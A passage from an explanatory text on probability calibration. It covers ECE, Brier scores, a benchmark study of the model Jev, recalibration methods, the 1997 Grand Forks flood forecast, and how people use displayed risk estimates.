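
| Model | ECE | Brier score | Part of the Brier score due to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 0.077 | less than 0.001 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.024 |

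The last column comes from splitting the Brier score. When every case in a bin has the same estimate, the score equals

Σ (*n_b*/*N*)(*p_b* − *f_b*)² + Σ (*n_b*/*N*) *f_b*(1 − *f_b*).

The first sum measures miscalibration, which recalibration can remove. The second sum is small when the model separates cases into groups in which the outcome almost always or almost never occurs. Halving the doubled model's estimates would lower its score from 0.101 to 0.077.

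### Weaknesses of ECE

The base-rate model has the best ECE of the three, although it gives doctors no information about individual patients. Anyone who compares models by ECE therefore needs a second measure, such as the Brier score or the AUROC.

Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a model estimates 2% for 100 patients whose true frequency is 10%, and 10% for another 100 whose true frequency is 2%. If one bin covers 0% to 20%, its average estimate and observed frequency are both 6%, so the ECE is 0 even though the model ranks the lower-risk group as higher risk.

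Narrower bins avoid this but leave fewer cases in each. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction, so chance gaps don't cancel. In a bin of 100 cases with a true frequency of 80%, the average chance gap is about 3 points even if the model is perfectly calibrated. An ECE of 0.03 could therefore be a real error in a sample of 100,000 cases but only noise in a sample of 1,000. Two teams' figures are comparable only if they used similar samples and the same bins.

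ECE also doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low, so a buyer can't use it to predict whether there will be too many alarms or too few. Comparing the average estimate with the overall frequency does show the direction. In Islam's test, the ECE was 0.086 and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 8.6 points. Those figures match, which can happen only if Jev was overconfident in nearly every bin.

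### Weighting the thresholds that matter

A summary score also has to decide how much each threshold counts. Let a false alarm cost *t* and a miss cost 1 − *t*, so that the best threshold is *t*. A patient with an estimate of *p* who falls ill is a miss at every threshold from *p* up to 1. Adding up the cost over those thresholds, and doubling it, gives

∫ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)²,

where the integral runs from *p* to 1. This is the patient's contribution to the Brier score. The same calculation for a healthy patient gives *p*². The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost of a model's decisions over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, with every threshold counting equally.

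*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) argues that few users have the error costs that common scores assume. Accuracy is an especially poor fit, because it puts all the weight on a decision threshold of 50%. Log loss gives the most weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, where one kind of error costs almost nothing. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't correspond to any set of weights. Changing one patient's estimate affects only the cost of decisions about that patient, but its effect on ECE depends on which other patients are in the same bin.

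Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights to suit the likely users. For example, hospitals might use the sepsis models only at thresholds between 5% and 20%, with each threshold in this range equally likely.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Average cost per 1,000 patients, thresholds 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 0.077 | 50 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0 | 0.090 | 79 |
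| Doubled | 0.100 | 0.101 | 57 |

ECE and the Brier score both rank the doubled model last, but these hospitals would do much better with it than with the base-rate model. At worst, it reports 80% for patients whose risk is about 40%, and no hospital in this range would treat those patients differently because of that error.

The evidence from real decisions is weaker than the mathematics. In one case study, Schneider and colleagues ranked forecasting models by how much a wind farm would earn from bids based on each model's forecasts, then compared this ranking with the rankings from different scores. The median correlation was −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for the weighted scores, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The weighted scores were only a slight guide to earnings, and their correlations were negative in some of the repeated tests. A company that knows its own costs should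 use them directly to compare models.

### Splitting by group and question type

A model can be well calibrated overall even when its probabilities are too high for one group and too low for another, as happened with the small and large card payments above. A hospital would discover such errors only by making a separate table for each ward.

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a University of Bonn study, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10. They wrote one set of instructions for each dataset and froze it before the test.

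| Kind of question | Average estimate | Observed frequency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 22 datasets | Usually above accuracy | Varies by dataset | 0.028 |
| One yes/no question about a text, eight datasets | 46.5% "yes" | 51.8% | 0.052 |
| Many yes/no questions about the same text | 20.9% "yes" | 4.1% | 0.168 |

The first row supports TypeSafe's claim less strongly than it appears to, because three large datasets supplied 63% of the choice answers. When each dataset counts equally, the average ECE rises to 0.061. ECE was 0.03 or less on 11 of the 22 datasets, but reached 0.279 on Emotion, where Jev had to name the feeling in a short message. Calibration was generally worst where accuracy was low, and Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets.

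In the third row, each text came with a list of labels, such as 28 emotions or eight kinds of harmful content, and a separate yes/no question for each label. Jev answers each question without considering the others, so its probabilities don't reflect that only one or two emotions usually apply. If a website's posts followed the same pattern and it added up the probabilities to decide how many moderators to hire, it would plan for five times as many harmful posts as it would get.

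Jev's accuracy also varied by language on a reading test in 122 language varieties, from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. A company with customers in several languages should therefore check each language separately.

The probabilities were also unreliable when Jev had to choose one action after another. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, its top probability averaged 43%, but its choices matched those of an expert program only 17.9% of the time. Part of this gap exists because the expert searches in a fixed order when other orders may be equally good. Still, Deußer and colleagues conclude that calibration on single questions doesn't extend to sequences of decisions.

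On average, Jev was about as well calibrated as Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with downloadable weights. Deußer and colleagues calculated the same probabilities from Qwen and found an average ECE of 0.075 over the 33 datasets with choice or yes/no questions, compared with 0.074 for Jev. Qwen did worse on single yes/no questions (0.113 against Jev's 0.052) but better on long lists of them (0.119 against 0.168).

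### When the ranking is good but the numbers are wrong

Despite these errors, Jev's more confident answers were usually more accurate. When the Bonn researchers kept only the more confident half of its answers on Banking77, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3%. Its ECE on the same dataset was 0.087. A bank could use Jev's confidence to decide which messages need a person, even though the confidence figures are too high.

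A model can rank cases well and still make poor decisions if the threshold is wrong. On a set of 116 prompts, some of which tried to hijack an AI system, Jev had an AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold of 50%, it caught only half of the attacks and raised no false alarms, so the threshold was too high. With long lists of labels, 50% was usually too low, and the best thresholds for the 28 emotions had a median of 86%.

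Deußer and colleagues chose new thresholds on 1,000 training examples for several datasets. They measured the results by the F1 score,

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of true positives, FP of false alarms and FN of misses. A perfect classifier scores 1. For eight kinds of unfair term in online contracts, the new thresholds raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. On a German dataset of contract clauses that might be legally void, F1 stayed at 0.20, because Jev's scores didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to help.

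F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, so a consumer group that mainly wants to avoid missing unfair terms would need lower thresholds than these. Moving a threshold doesn't change the probabilities, so anyone who wants to add them up or use them in a cost calculation still has to recalibrate them.

### Recalibrating

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's scores. If *s* is the score, or the logarithm of the odds when the model reports a probability, the new estimate is

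1/(1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).

The labelled cases determine the two constants. Changing *b* multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the base-rate correction does. Changing *a* moves the estimates closer to or further from 50%.

Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a single constant, the temperature *T*, before turning them into probabilities. A user who sees only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become about 52%, 28% and 20%. *Probability Calibration*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning toolkit Ludwig, notes that temperatures above 1 reduce overconfidence and that the top answer never changes.

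The choice between temperature scaling and Platt scaling depends on the error. Temperature scaling suits a model that is generally overconfident. It can't correct Jev's answers to long lists of yes/no questions, where the average estimate needs to fall from 21% to 4%. Raising the temperature would move the estimates below 50% up towards 50%. Lowering it would reduce those estimates but raise the ones above 50%, many of which are already too high. Platt scaling can lower all of them. Reducing an estimate from 21% to 4% means dividing its odds by about six.

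A third method, isotonic regression, replaces the formula with a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It can fit more complicated errors, but it needs more labelled cases because it has more to estimate.

Islam fitted a temperature to Jev's answers about banking messages. With 50 labels, the median expected calibration error (ECE) on other messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. Either a single temperature was too simple to remove the remaining error, or the error came from chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the bins.

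In another test, Jev needed the opposite correction. According to Islam, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared Jev's answers about Texas police reports of car crashes with human labels. The best value of *a* was 1.63, which means that Jev's estimates were too close to 50%. If *b* is zero, this correction turns 80% into about 90%. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.023 to 0.007. A bank that applied the crash-report correction would make Jev's overconfidence worse.

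Recalibration can't restore information that the model left out. A probability of exactly 0 stays at 0 at any temperature, so the model would still be wrong on the 6.2% of banking messages where it gave the correct option a probability of 0.

### Testing on fresh cases

A correction nearly always looks good on the cases used to fit it, because it fits their chance errors too. A company with 600 labelled cases could use 300 to fit the correction and the other 300 to test it. With fewer cases, it can divide them into five parts and, for each part, test a correction fitted to the other four. If it tries several methods and keeps the best, it needs a further set of cases to test that method fairly.

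Thresholds should also be tested on new examples. When Deußer and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen on 1,000 examples of attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules, the F1 score on new examples fell from 0.743 to 0.726. The usual threshold of 50% would have been slightly better.

Islam also used fresh messages to set a rule for which messages go to a person. If the bank wants 95% of the automatic answers to be right, about 58% to 60% of the messages can be answered without a person. Islam based the threshold on measured accuracy, so Jev's probabilities didn't have to be correct.

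The result applies to the version that the company tested. Deußer and colleagues used jev-1.13.0 throughout, and they warn that the name "jev-latest" will probably point to newer versions. If a company uses that name, its probabilities could suddenly become miscalibrated even though it has changed nothing.

### Questions with known probabilities

Outcomes can only show whether estimates are right on average over a group. To test single estimates, a researcher needs questions about events whose exact probability is known. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built a dataset of 365 such questions, Sys1Cal-v1, by writing 92 problems in several ways. Some state the probability of an event directly, while others require a calculation from counts or with Bayes' rule. Porcedda asked Jev each question ten times in each of its three formats and averaged the answers.

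| Format | Average error | Overlap with the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 8 points | 0.918 |
| Score, ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true" | 11 points | 0.886 |
| Choice between "true" and "false" | 24 points | 0.764 |

The overlap is 1 minus the average error. The questions in all three formats were about the same events, so the answers should have matched. In the choice format, Jev tended to give "true" a very high probability whenever the real probability was above 50%.

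An error of this size can reverse a decision. In Porcedda's example, a wrong action costs 100 and passing the case to a person costs 45. Jev's choice format gives a statement a probability of 63.2%. Acting as if the statement is true then has an expected cost of 36.8, so the software does that. A correction fitted to the dataset lowers the probability to 40%, which raises that expected cost to 60. The software would instead act as if the statement is false, at an expected cost of 40.

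Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third answer, "uncertain", which the choice format leaves out before rescaling the other two. A formula based on this idea raised the overlap for choice questions from 0.764 to 0.880. But Porcedda derived the formula from the same questions used to measure the improvement, and other explanations could fit the pattern equally well.

These results seem to contradict the Bonn study, where choice questions had the lowest calibration error, but the tasks were very different. Most of the Bonn questions had one right answer that a good reader could find in the text or already knew. Sys1Cal-v1 consists of questions where even a perfect reader should remain uncertain, and many of them require arithmetic, which TypeSafe lists among Jev's weaknesses. An exaggerated preference for the most likely option does much more harm when the options are close than when that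 option is nearly always right. In a test that Islam cites, Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time.

### Probabilities that should add up

Another test is whether the probabilities are consistent with each other, which can be checked without knowing any outcomes. For example, if a text has a 70% chance of supporting a claim, it must have a 30% chance of not supporting it. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether Jev's answers follow such rules. Jev answered ten questions about each of 160 items, and each item had three labels of which exactly one applied. Some questions were about whether a label applied, some about whether it did not, and one was a choice among all three.

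Jev's probabilities for a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%, but they were off by 6.4 points on average. Repeating identical requests produced much smaller differences, so random variation can't explain the gap. The gap was largest where Jev was uncertain. It was about 14 points for estimates between 30% and 70%, but under 2 points for estimates below 10% or above 90%. In 31 of 480 pairs, Jev gave both a statement and its opposite at least a 50% chance, so the wording of the question would have determined what the software did.

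When Li and colleagues asked a separate yes/no question about each of the three labels, the probabilities added up to 114% on average. A clinic that asked about three diagnoses this way would expect 114 diagnoses for every 100 patients, even though each patient can have only one. A choice question avoids this because its probabilities always add up to 100%. But the two formats gave probabilities for the same label that differed by 9 points on average, so a threshold set for one format can be wrong for the other.

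Qwen did worse, missing by 29 points when the researchers read its probabilities from the first word of its answer and by 12 when they asked it to write them out. But passing this test doesn't make probabilities useful. A model that gave every label a probability of one third would pass perfectly without distinguishing one text from another. The test is most useful as a quick first check, since some of a model's probabilities must be wrong if it fails badly.

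### Can a vendor calibrate a model for data it has not seen?

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that TypeSafe's claim can't hold in general because calibration depends on the cases as well as the model. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mixtures of email. Jev gives the same probability to the same email and question at both. If 70% of the emails given a certain probability are spam at one company and 40% at the other, that probability can't be right for both. Molas concludes that users should treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well, and recalibrate them with a few hundred labelled examples of their own.

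This argument correctly rules out a guarantee. It follows from the definition of calibration, and better training can't change that. The size of the error depends on how far the text settles the answer. When the text does settle it, as it usually does in identifying a language, the right probability is nearly the same everywhere. Jev's ECE for identifying languages was 0.003. The argument is strongest when the answer depends on facts outside the text, such as a company's usual customers or its own definition of a complaint.

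On half of the choice datasets in the Bonn study, Jev's average error was 3 points or less without any local data, so many users could have relied on its probabilities with little harm. But errors on the other datasets reached 28 points, and banking messages and crash reports needed corrections in opposite directions. Without labels, a buyer could not have known which case applied.

The results on public data may also overstate Jev's performance. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, Jev did better on subjects that require calculation than on the rest, while both open models in the study did worse on them. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training included MMLU questions. If so, its accuracy and calibration could be worse on a company's private documents than on long-established tests.

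Molas's argument doesn't cover some of the failures. In one example he cites, Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. The question contained everything needed for the right answer, so a difference between the vendor's data and the user's can't excuse the error. It can't excuse the differences between question formats either, because the cases were the same in each format. TypeSafe could fix such errors without seeing any customer's data.

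It also matters what a vendor compares its probabilities with. Islam notes that TypeSafe's launch post used the predictions of the largest language models as its reference and gave no calibration figures. Agreement with another model isn't calibration unless that model is calibrated on the same cases. A vendor would be more helpful if it reported the error against real outcomes for each dataset, question format and version. A buyer could then use the figure for the dataset most like its own cases to decide how many labels to collect before relying on the probabilities.

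## Giving a probability to a person who decides

In late February 1997, the United States National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would peak that spring at 47.5 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet with normal rain and snow. It gave no probability for either figure. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials added 3 feet to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet. The levees gave way on 18 April, and the river peaked four days later at 54.4 feet. The flood killed nobody in the area but did $3.6 billion of damage in the two cities.

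### How people read the river forecast

*Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) examined the forecasts and the responsibilities of the people who used them. The online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century* quotes Pielke's account of interviews with local decision makers in May 1997 in its chapter *El Niño Policy Issues*. Some had taken the two forecast figures as the lowest and highest possible crests. Others, including the local newspaper, had treated 49 feet as a maximum, and others had expected exactly 49 feet. Those who allowed for error gave estimates of it ranging from 1 to 6 feet.

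The figure of 49 feet was roughly the middle of the range. *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's assessment of the flood, says the river had about a 50% chance of cresting at or above the outlook's higher figure. At East Grand Forks, the river had reached or passed the higher figure in 6 of 12 outlooks, counting 1997. Anyone who read 49 feet as a maximum was ruling out crests that had about an even chance of occurring.

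Repetition made the forecast seem more certain than it was. The National Weather Service quoted 49 feet for more than six weeks, even after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April, while its forecasters were still working out the effect of the new snow. It raised the forecast to 50 feet on 14 April and then raised it further in small steps. By the time it forecast 54 feet, on the evening of 18 April, levees had already failed on both sides of the river. Many residents had also felt ready because 49 feet was only 0.2 feet above the record from 1979, a flood that the city had survived.

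### What a probability would have added

The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* lists 11 earlier outlooks for East Grand Forks, from 1980 to 1996, with the crests that followed. The river rose more than 3 feet above the outlook once, in 1989. By a simple count, the chance of a crest above 52 feet is 1 in 11, or 9%.

Eleven cases are too few to estimate the chance reliably by counting, and the record upstream at Fargo is more worrying, because the river there had risen more than 6 feet above two of ten earlier outlooks. Another method uses the size of every error at East Grand Forks, including those in years when the river stayed lower than expected. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 4.5 feet. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on the outlook, the river had a 25% chance of passing 52 feet, which is 3/4.5, or 0.67, standard deviations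 above the outlook.

The statistician Nate Silver also worked from the service's past errors, and his article *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012) gives about a 35% chance of water over the levees. The article puts the levees at 52 feet, while MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009) puts them at a little over 51. For a 51-foot levee, the normal distribution gives 33%, close to Silver's figure. The 33% may be somewhat too high, because the two largest errors, about 9 feet each, came in years when the river fell short of the outlook.

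These estimates are far apart, but even the lowest would have been useful. If extra protection is certain to work, it is worth paying for when it costs less than the chance of a flood multiplied by the damage.

| Chance of water over the levees | Basis | Most that protection was worth |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Count of earlier outlooks | $330 million |
| 25% | Normal distribution, 52-foot levee | $900 million |
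| 35% | Silver's estimate | $1,260 million |

Nobody knew the damage in advance, and emergency levees can fail, so the real limits were lower, but they were still high enough to justify a lot of sandbagging. Governments have since spent about $400 million on stronger levees and flood walls in Grand Forks, according to MPR News. That is about 11% of the damage from that flood.

With a probability, officials would also have seen other choices. Fargo gave up certain streets to save the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. The National Research Council notes that Grand Forks officials had wanted a single number, and that leaving out the uncertainty in effect passed their responsibility to the forecasters. The Weather Service could estimate how likely the river was to pass 52 feet but, as Pielke also concluded, it should not have decided how much risk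 the city should accept.

The Weather Service later introduced forecasts that give the probability of each crest level. In 2009 the Red River reached a record 40.8 feet at Fargo, a level with about a 5% chance in the forecast. MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013) reports that the high water still caught Fargo and neighbouring Moorhead by surprise and set off an intense effort to keep it out. One flood can't show that 5% was the wrong figure, since events with that probability should happen one time in 20. But it suggests that people can have the right probability and still not prepare for what it implies.

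### Do people use probabilities well?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to probabilities in two tasks. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each 20 cases.

In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw a model's estimate of the chance of rain, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 people played bank officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. A correct decision earned up to 10 cents and a wrong one cost up to 10 cents. In both tasks, people also rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

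Different groups saw different versions of the estimates. One group saw the raw output of a neural network. Another saw the same output after isotonic regression, which cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Two more groups saw the raw and the recalibrated estimates after a further correction, based on prospect theory. This theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A person who reads the probability *p* acts as though it were

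*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, a value that an earlier survey had found for Americans. With that value, 10% feels like 17% and 90% feels like 79%. The correction runs the function backwards, so it shows a 17% chance as about 10% and pushes high estimates up. A fifth group saw numbers like the corrected ones, but with outcomes drawn at random.

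The researchers then measured how closely each person's ratings correlated with the model's predictions. Recalibration alone barely changed the correlation, raising it marginally for rain and lowering it slightly for loans. Recalibration plus the prospect-theory correction gave the highest correlation in both tasks. The difference was statistically significant against every other version except, in the loan task, the corrected raw estimates. Trust was lowest in the group with random outcomes and about the same in all the others.

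This is weaker evidence against calibration than it looks. A correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall with the estimates, so it is barely affected by the errors that recalibration fixes. If people responded in proportion to the doubled sepsis model's estimates, their ratings would correlate equally well with the doubled and original estimates, even though they would be acting on twice the real risk. An average correction of a few percentage points may also be too small to change anyone's rating on a five-point scale.

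The bonuses in the loan task are more informative. The recalibrated model predicted repayment correctly for about 81% of loans. Someone who always followed its prediction and gave the top or bottom rating would have earned about $1.20 on average over 20 loans. The average bonus was $0.31. That average includes people who saw random outcomes, for whom no strategy could have worked, but they were only a fifth of the total. Most participants earned much less than they could have, either because they went against the model or because they gave moderate ratings when extreme ones paid more.

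The prospect-theory correction has its own drawback. It would display a patient's 17% risk of sepsis as 10%. A doctor who reads the number intuitively might then react about as strongly as she should, but one who compares it with the hospital's 15% threshold would leave the patient untreated. The correction therefore suits a weather app better than a ward with a written threshold.

Earlier experiments had mixed results, as Nizri and colleagues summarise them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that seeing a model's confidence helped people to trust it more when trust was warranted, but did not by itself improve the joint decisions. It also mattered whether people had enough knowledge that the model lacked to make up for its errors. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that confidence figures on single predictions had little effect on trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy had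 more. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made a model overstate its confidence, and people's final answers became more accurate, presumably because they had been giving its advice too little weight. The same exaggeration would do harm where people already rely too heavily on a model.

Most of these studies judge people by how often they end up right or how closely they follow the model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object to using final accuracy to measure the quality of decisions. A doctor who acts on the most likely diagnosis has not reasoned badly if the patient has a rarer one. A doctor who tests for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, when psoriasis is more likely may be making the better decision, because missing a melanoma is much worse. An experiment that scored her answer as "wrong" would penalise the behaviour that probabilities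 are meant to support. A better experiment would state how harmful each error is and measure the total harm from people's decisions with each display.

### When the person knows something the model doesn't

Gopalan and Hu proved that people who decide from a calibrated estimate alone can do no better than to take it at face value. The theorem doesn't cover people who have other information, which, as Jessica Hullman points out in a 2024 blog post, is the usual reason for having an expert. If a doctor knew nothing beyond the model's number, the hospital could automate the decision. Experts often do know more. For example, call workers at a child-protection hotline appear to have used other information to override wrong scores, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

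A calibrated probability doesn't show how much of the expert's knowledge it already includes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) showed that a person with extra information may be unable to find the best policy from calibrated estimates. In an invented example from the sepsis hospital, the model gives 100 patients a calibrated estimate of 30% and another 100 a calibrated estimate of 50%. Before seeing the estimate, the doctor examines each patient and records whether the patient worries her.

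| Model's estimate | Doctor's impression | Patients | Sepsis cases | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Worried | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 30% | Not worried | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| 50% | Worried | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 50% | Not worried | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Among the patients who worry a clinician, those with an estimated risk of 30% can be at higher risk than those with an estimate of 50%. This can happen if her worry about the 50% patients comes from their fast pulse and rapid breathing, which the model's estimate already includes, while her worry about the 30% patients comes from something that isn't in the records, such as mottled skin or a family's account of sudden confusion.

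Suppose the treatment has serious side effects and a threshold of 60%, so a false alarm counts as much as 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, caught cases. The doctor's best policy is to treat the patients who worry her and have the *lower* model estimate. This catches 28 cases and raises 12 false alarms, for a net benefit of 28 − (12 × 1.5) = 10. Treating the worrying patients with the higher estimate looks more sensible, but it catches 30 cases and raises 30 false alarms, for a net benefit of 30 − 45 = −15. If she relies on the model alone, she treats nobody, for a net benefit of 0. No doctor would guess the best policy from the screen, and she would probably think it was a mistake if somebody proposed it.

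Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose fixing this by aligning the model's confidence with the person's. In an aligned system, the true risk never falls when the model's estimate rises, the doctor's own concern rises, or both do. She can then follow her instinct that two warnings are worse than one. The hospital could do this by recalibrating the model separately for patients who worry her and patients who don't. The 40 patients at 30% who worry her would get a new estimate of 70%, and the other 60 would get 3%. The remaining estimates would stay at 50%. A doctor with a threshold of 60% would then treat the right 40 patients by reading the number alone.

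For this, the hospital needs to know the doctor's impression from before she saw the estimate, along with the outcome, for many past patients. With only 40 patients at 30% who worried the doctor, the standard error of the 70% is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 525 such patients. A correction fitted to one doctor could also mislead another, because worry is less informative from a new doctor who worries about most patients than from an experienced one who seldom does.

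An easier measure is to list the model's inputs next to the estimate. The doctor can then see that the estimate accounts for the patient's pulse but not the condition of the skin, and adjust only for the skin. She still has to judge how much to adjust, but she is less likely to count the same sign twice.

Hullman raises another problem, which alignment doesn't remove. Doctors and hospitals may have to defend a single decision, perhaps in court, by showing that nobody could have made a better one with the information available. Calibration is measured over groups of cases, so showing that the model was calibrated is a weak defence of one decision. A record of what the doctor knew, what information the model used and which threshold applied would be a stronger defence.

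### Choosing how to display the estimate

The table shows five ways to present the same estimate to a person, using the example of the patient whose risk of sepsis is 40%.

| Display | Example | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "40% chance of sepsis" | Works with any threshold and with later tests | Conceals which patients the figure describes |
| Frequency | "Of 100 patients with readings like hers, about 40 developed sepsis" | Names the comparison group | Takes longer to read |
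| Verbal phrase | "Sepsis is quite likely" | Quick, and needs no arithmetic | Different readers supply different numbers |
| Set of possible answers | "Sepsis, pneumonia or heart failure" | Keeps several explanations in mind | Gives no order of likelihood |
| Bare recommendation | "Start antibiotics" | Fastest to act on | Conceals the costs and how close the call was |

People want forecasts in different forms. When the National Weather Service asked users of its flood forecasts, some preferred a single best estimate and others a range. Some would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet, and some said they would use only its highest value. A few wanted several crest levels with the chance of exceeding each. An organisation that keeps the probabilities can produce any of these from them, so it doesn't need to choose one form for everybody.

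A number suits anyone who has a threshold or expects more evidence, but it looks like a property of the person, as Angelina Jolie's 87% did. A frequency avoids this by naming the group, which prompts the reader to ask whether the patient belongs in it. In Grand Forks, forecasters could have told officials that the river had risen above the outlook in about half of past years, and once by more than 4 feet. Officials would have found it hard to mistake that for a maximum of 49 feet.

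The Weather Service's outlooks for that flood included qualifying language, but many users still came away with what its assessment calls a "false sense of precision". A plain warning at a press conference, that there would be more water than people had ever seen, seems to have worked much better. The National Research Council reports a dramatic increase in flood insurance purchases afterwards. The warning was vivid and prompted one clear action, but it would not have helped an engineer decide between a levee of 52 feet and one of 55. An organisation that uses words can at least define them. In the Weather Service's first outlook that year, "severe" flood potential meant a level at or above the existing record.

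#### Sets of possible answers

A prediction set lists every answer that the model can't reasonably rule out. Developers usually build such sets by conformal prediction, a method that guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the right answer. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs that patients send in. For sets that should contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, the simplest version works as follows:

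1. Take labelled photographs that the developer did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose that it is 0.88.
4. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.88, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

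If the model gives a new patient 45% for pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash), 25% for Lyme disease, 15% for a lymphoma of the skin and less than 12% for each other condition, the doctor sees the first three names. Because the labelled photographs set the cut-off, the method works without calibrated probabilities, provided that new patients resemble those in the photographs.

The 90% is an average over all patients, and some users mistake it for a statement about the patient in front of them. If four fifths of patients have common skin types, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them but only 70% of the rest, the average is still 90%. Developers can require the guarantee to hold within chosen groups, but this takes more labelled cases.

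A set also leaves out the probabilities a doctor needs to weigh the consequences of each choice. The lymphoma would look the same on the list at 15% as at 60%, though the higher figure might call for an urgent appointment. At 11% it would not appear at all, even if a biopsy was worth doing at 5%. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are the best aid for a cautious person who wants to limit the worst possible outcome. A calibrated probability has a much clearer use for someone who wants the lowest average loss. A model can provide both by listing the diagnoses to consider with a probability beside each. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, a set adds little because it can show doubt only by listing both answers.

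#### Bare recommendations

A recommendation makes sense when time is short and everyone has agreed on the action in advance. A reader's comment under Hullman's post cites a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2021), in which the median time to antibiotics fell from 3 hours to 2.3. The commenter, drawing on the medical literature on testing such models, calls this gain small but very hard to achieve, even with a decent model. Good predictions often fail to help because they arrive too late or fit badly into the working day, and displaying them differently won't fix either problem.

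People may follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two kinds of AI help for people reporting illegal online content, who had to pick the legal provision that applied. One kind explained the system's own answer. The other, called "evaluative", gave evidence for and against the possible answers and left the choice to the person. When the system was wrong, people with evaluative help were more accurate, and their mistakes were closer to the right provision. This advantage was smaller when the system wrongly suggested something outside the relevant law.

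That comparison didn't involve probabilities, so it can't show whether a number would have worked as well, but it does suggest keeping more than one answer visible. A hospital that wants the speed of a recommendation could display "Start antibiotics: 40% risk, treatment threshold 15%". A hurried doctor can act on the first two words, while one who has reason to use a 50% threshold for a frail patient can see from the same line that she should wait.

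## Spotting harm from unreliable scores in use

Some organisations deploy a model without testing its scores, and scores that passed a test can become unreliable later. In four well-documented cases, people or software treated a number or a label as more certain than it was. In each case, someone could have found the problem sooner by checking records that already existed.

### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

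Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Hospitals took a high score to mean that the patient was likely to develop sepsis.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with outcomes from more than 38,000 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of patients with sepsis and correctly cleared 83% of the others, according to Patient Safety Solutions. If 6% to 7% of the patients had sepsis, only 11% to 13% of those flagged had it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers also found "poor discrimination and calibration". Recalibration alone would not have fixed the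 model, because it also ranked patients badly.

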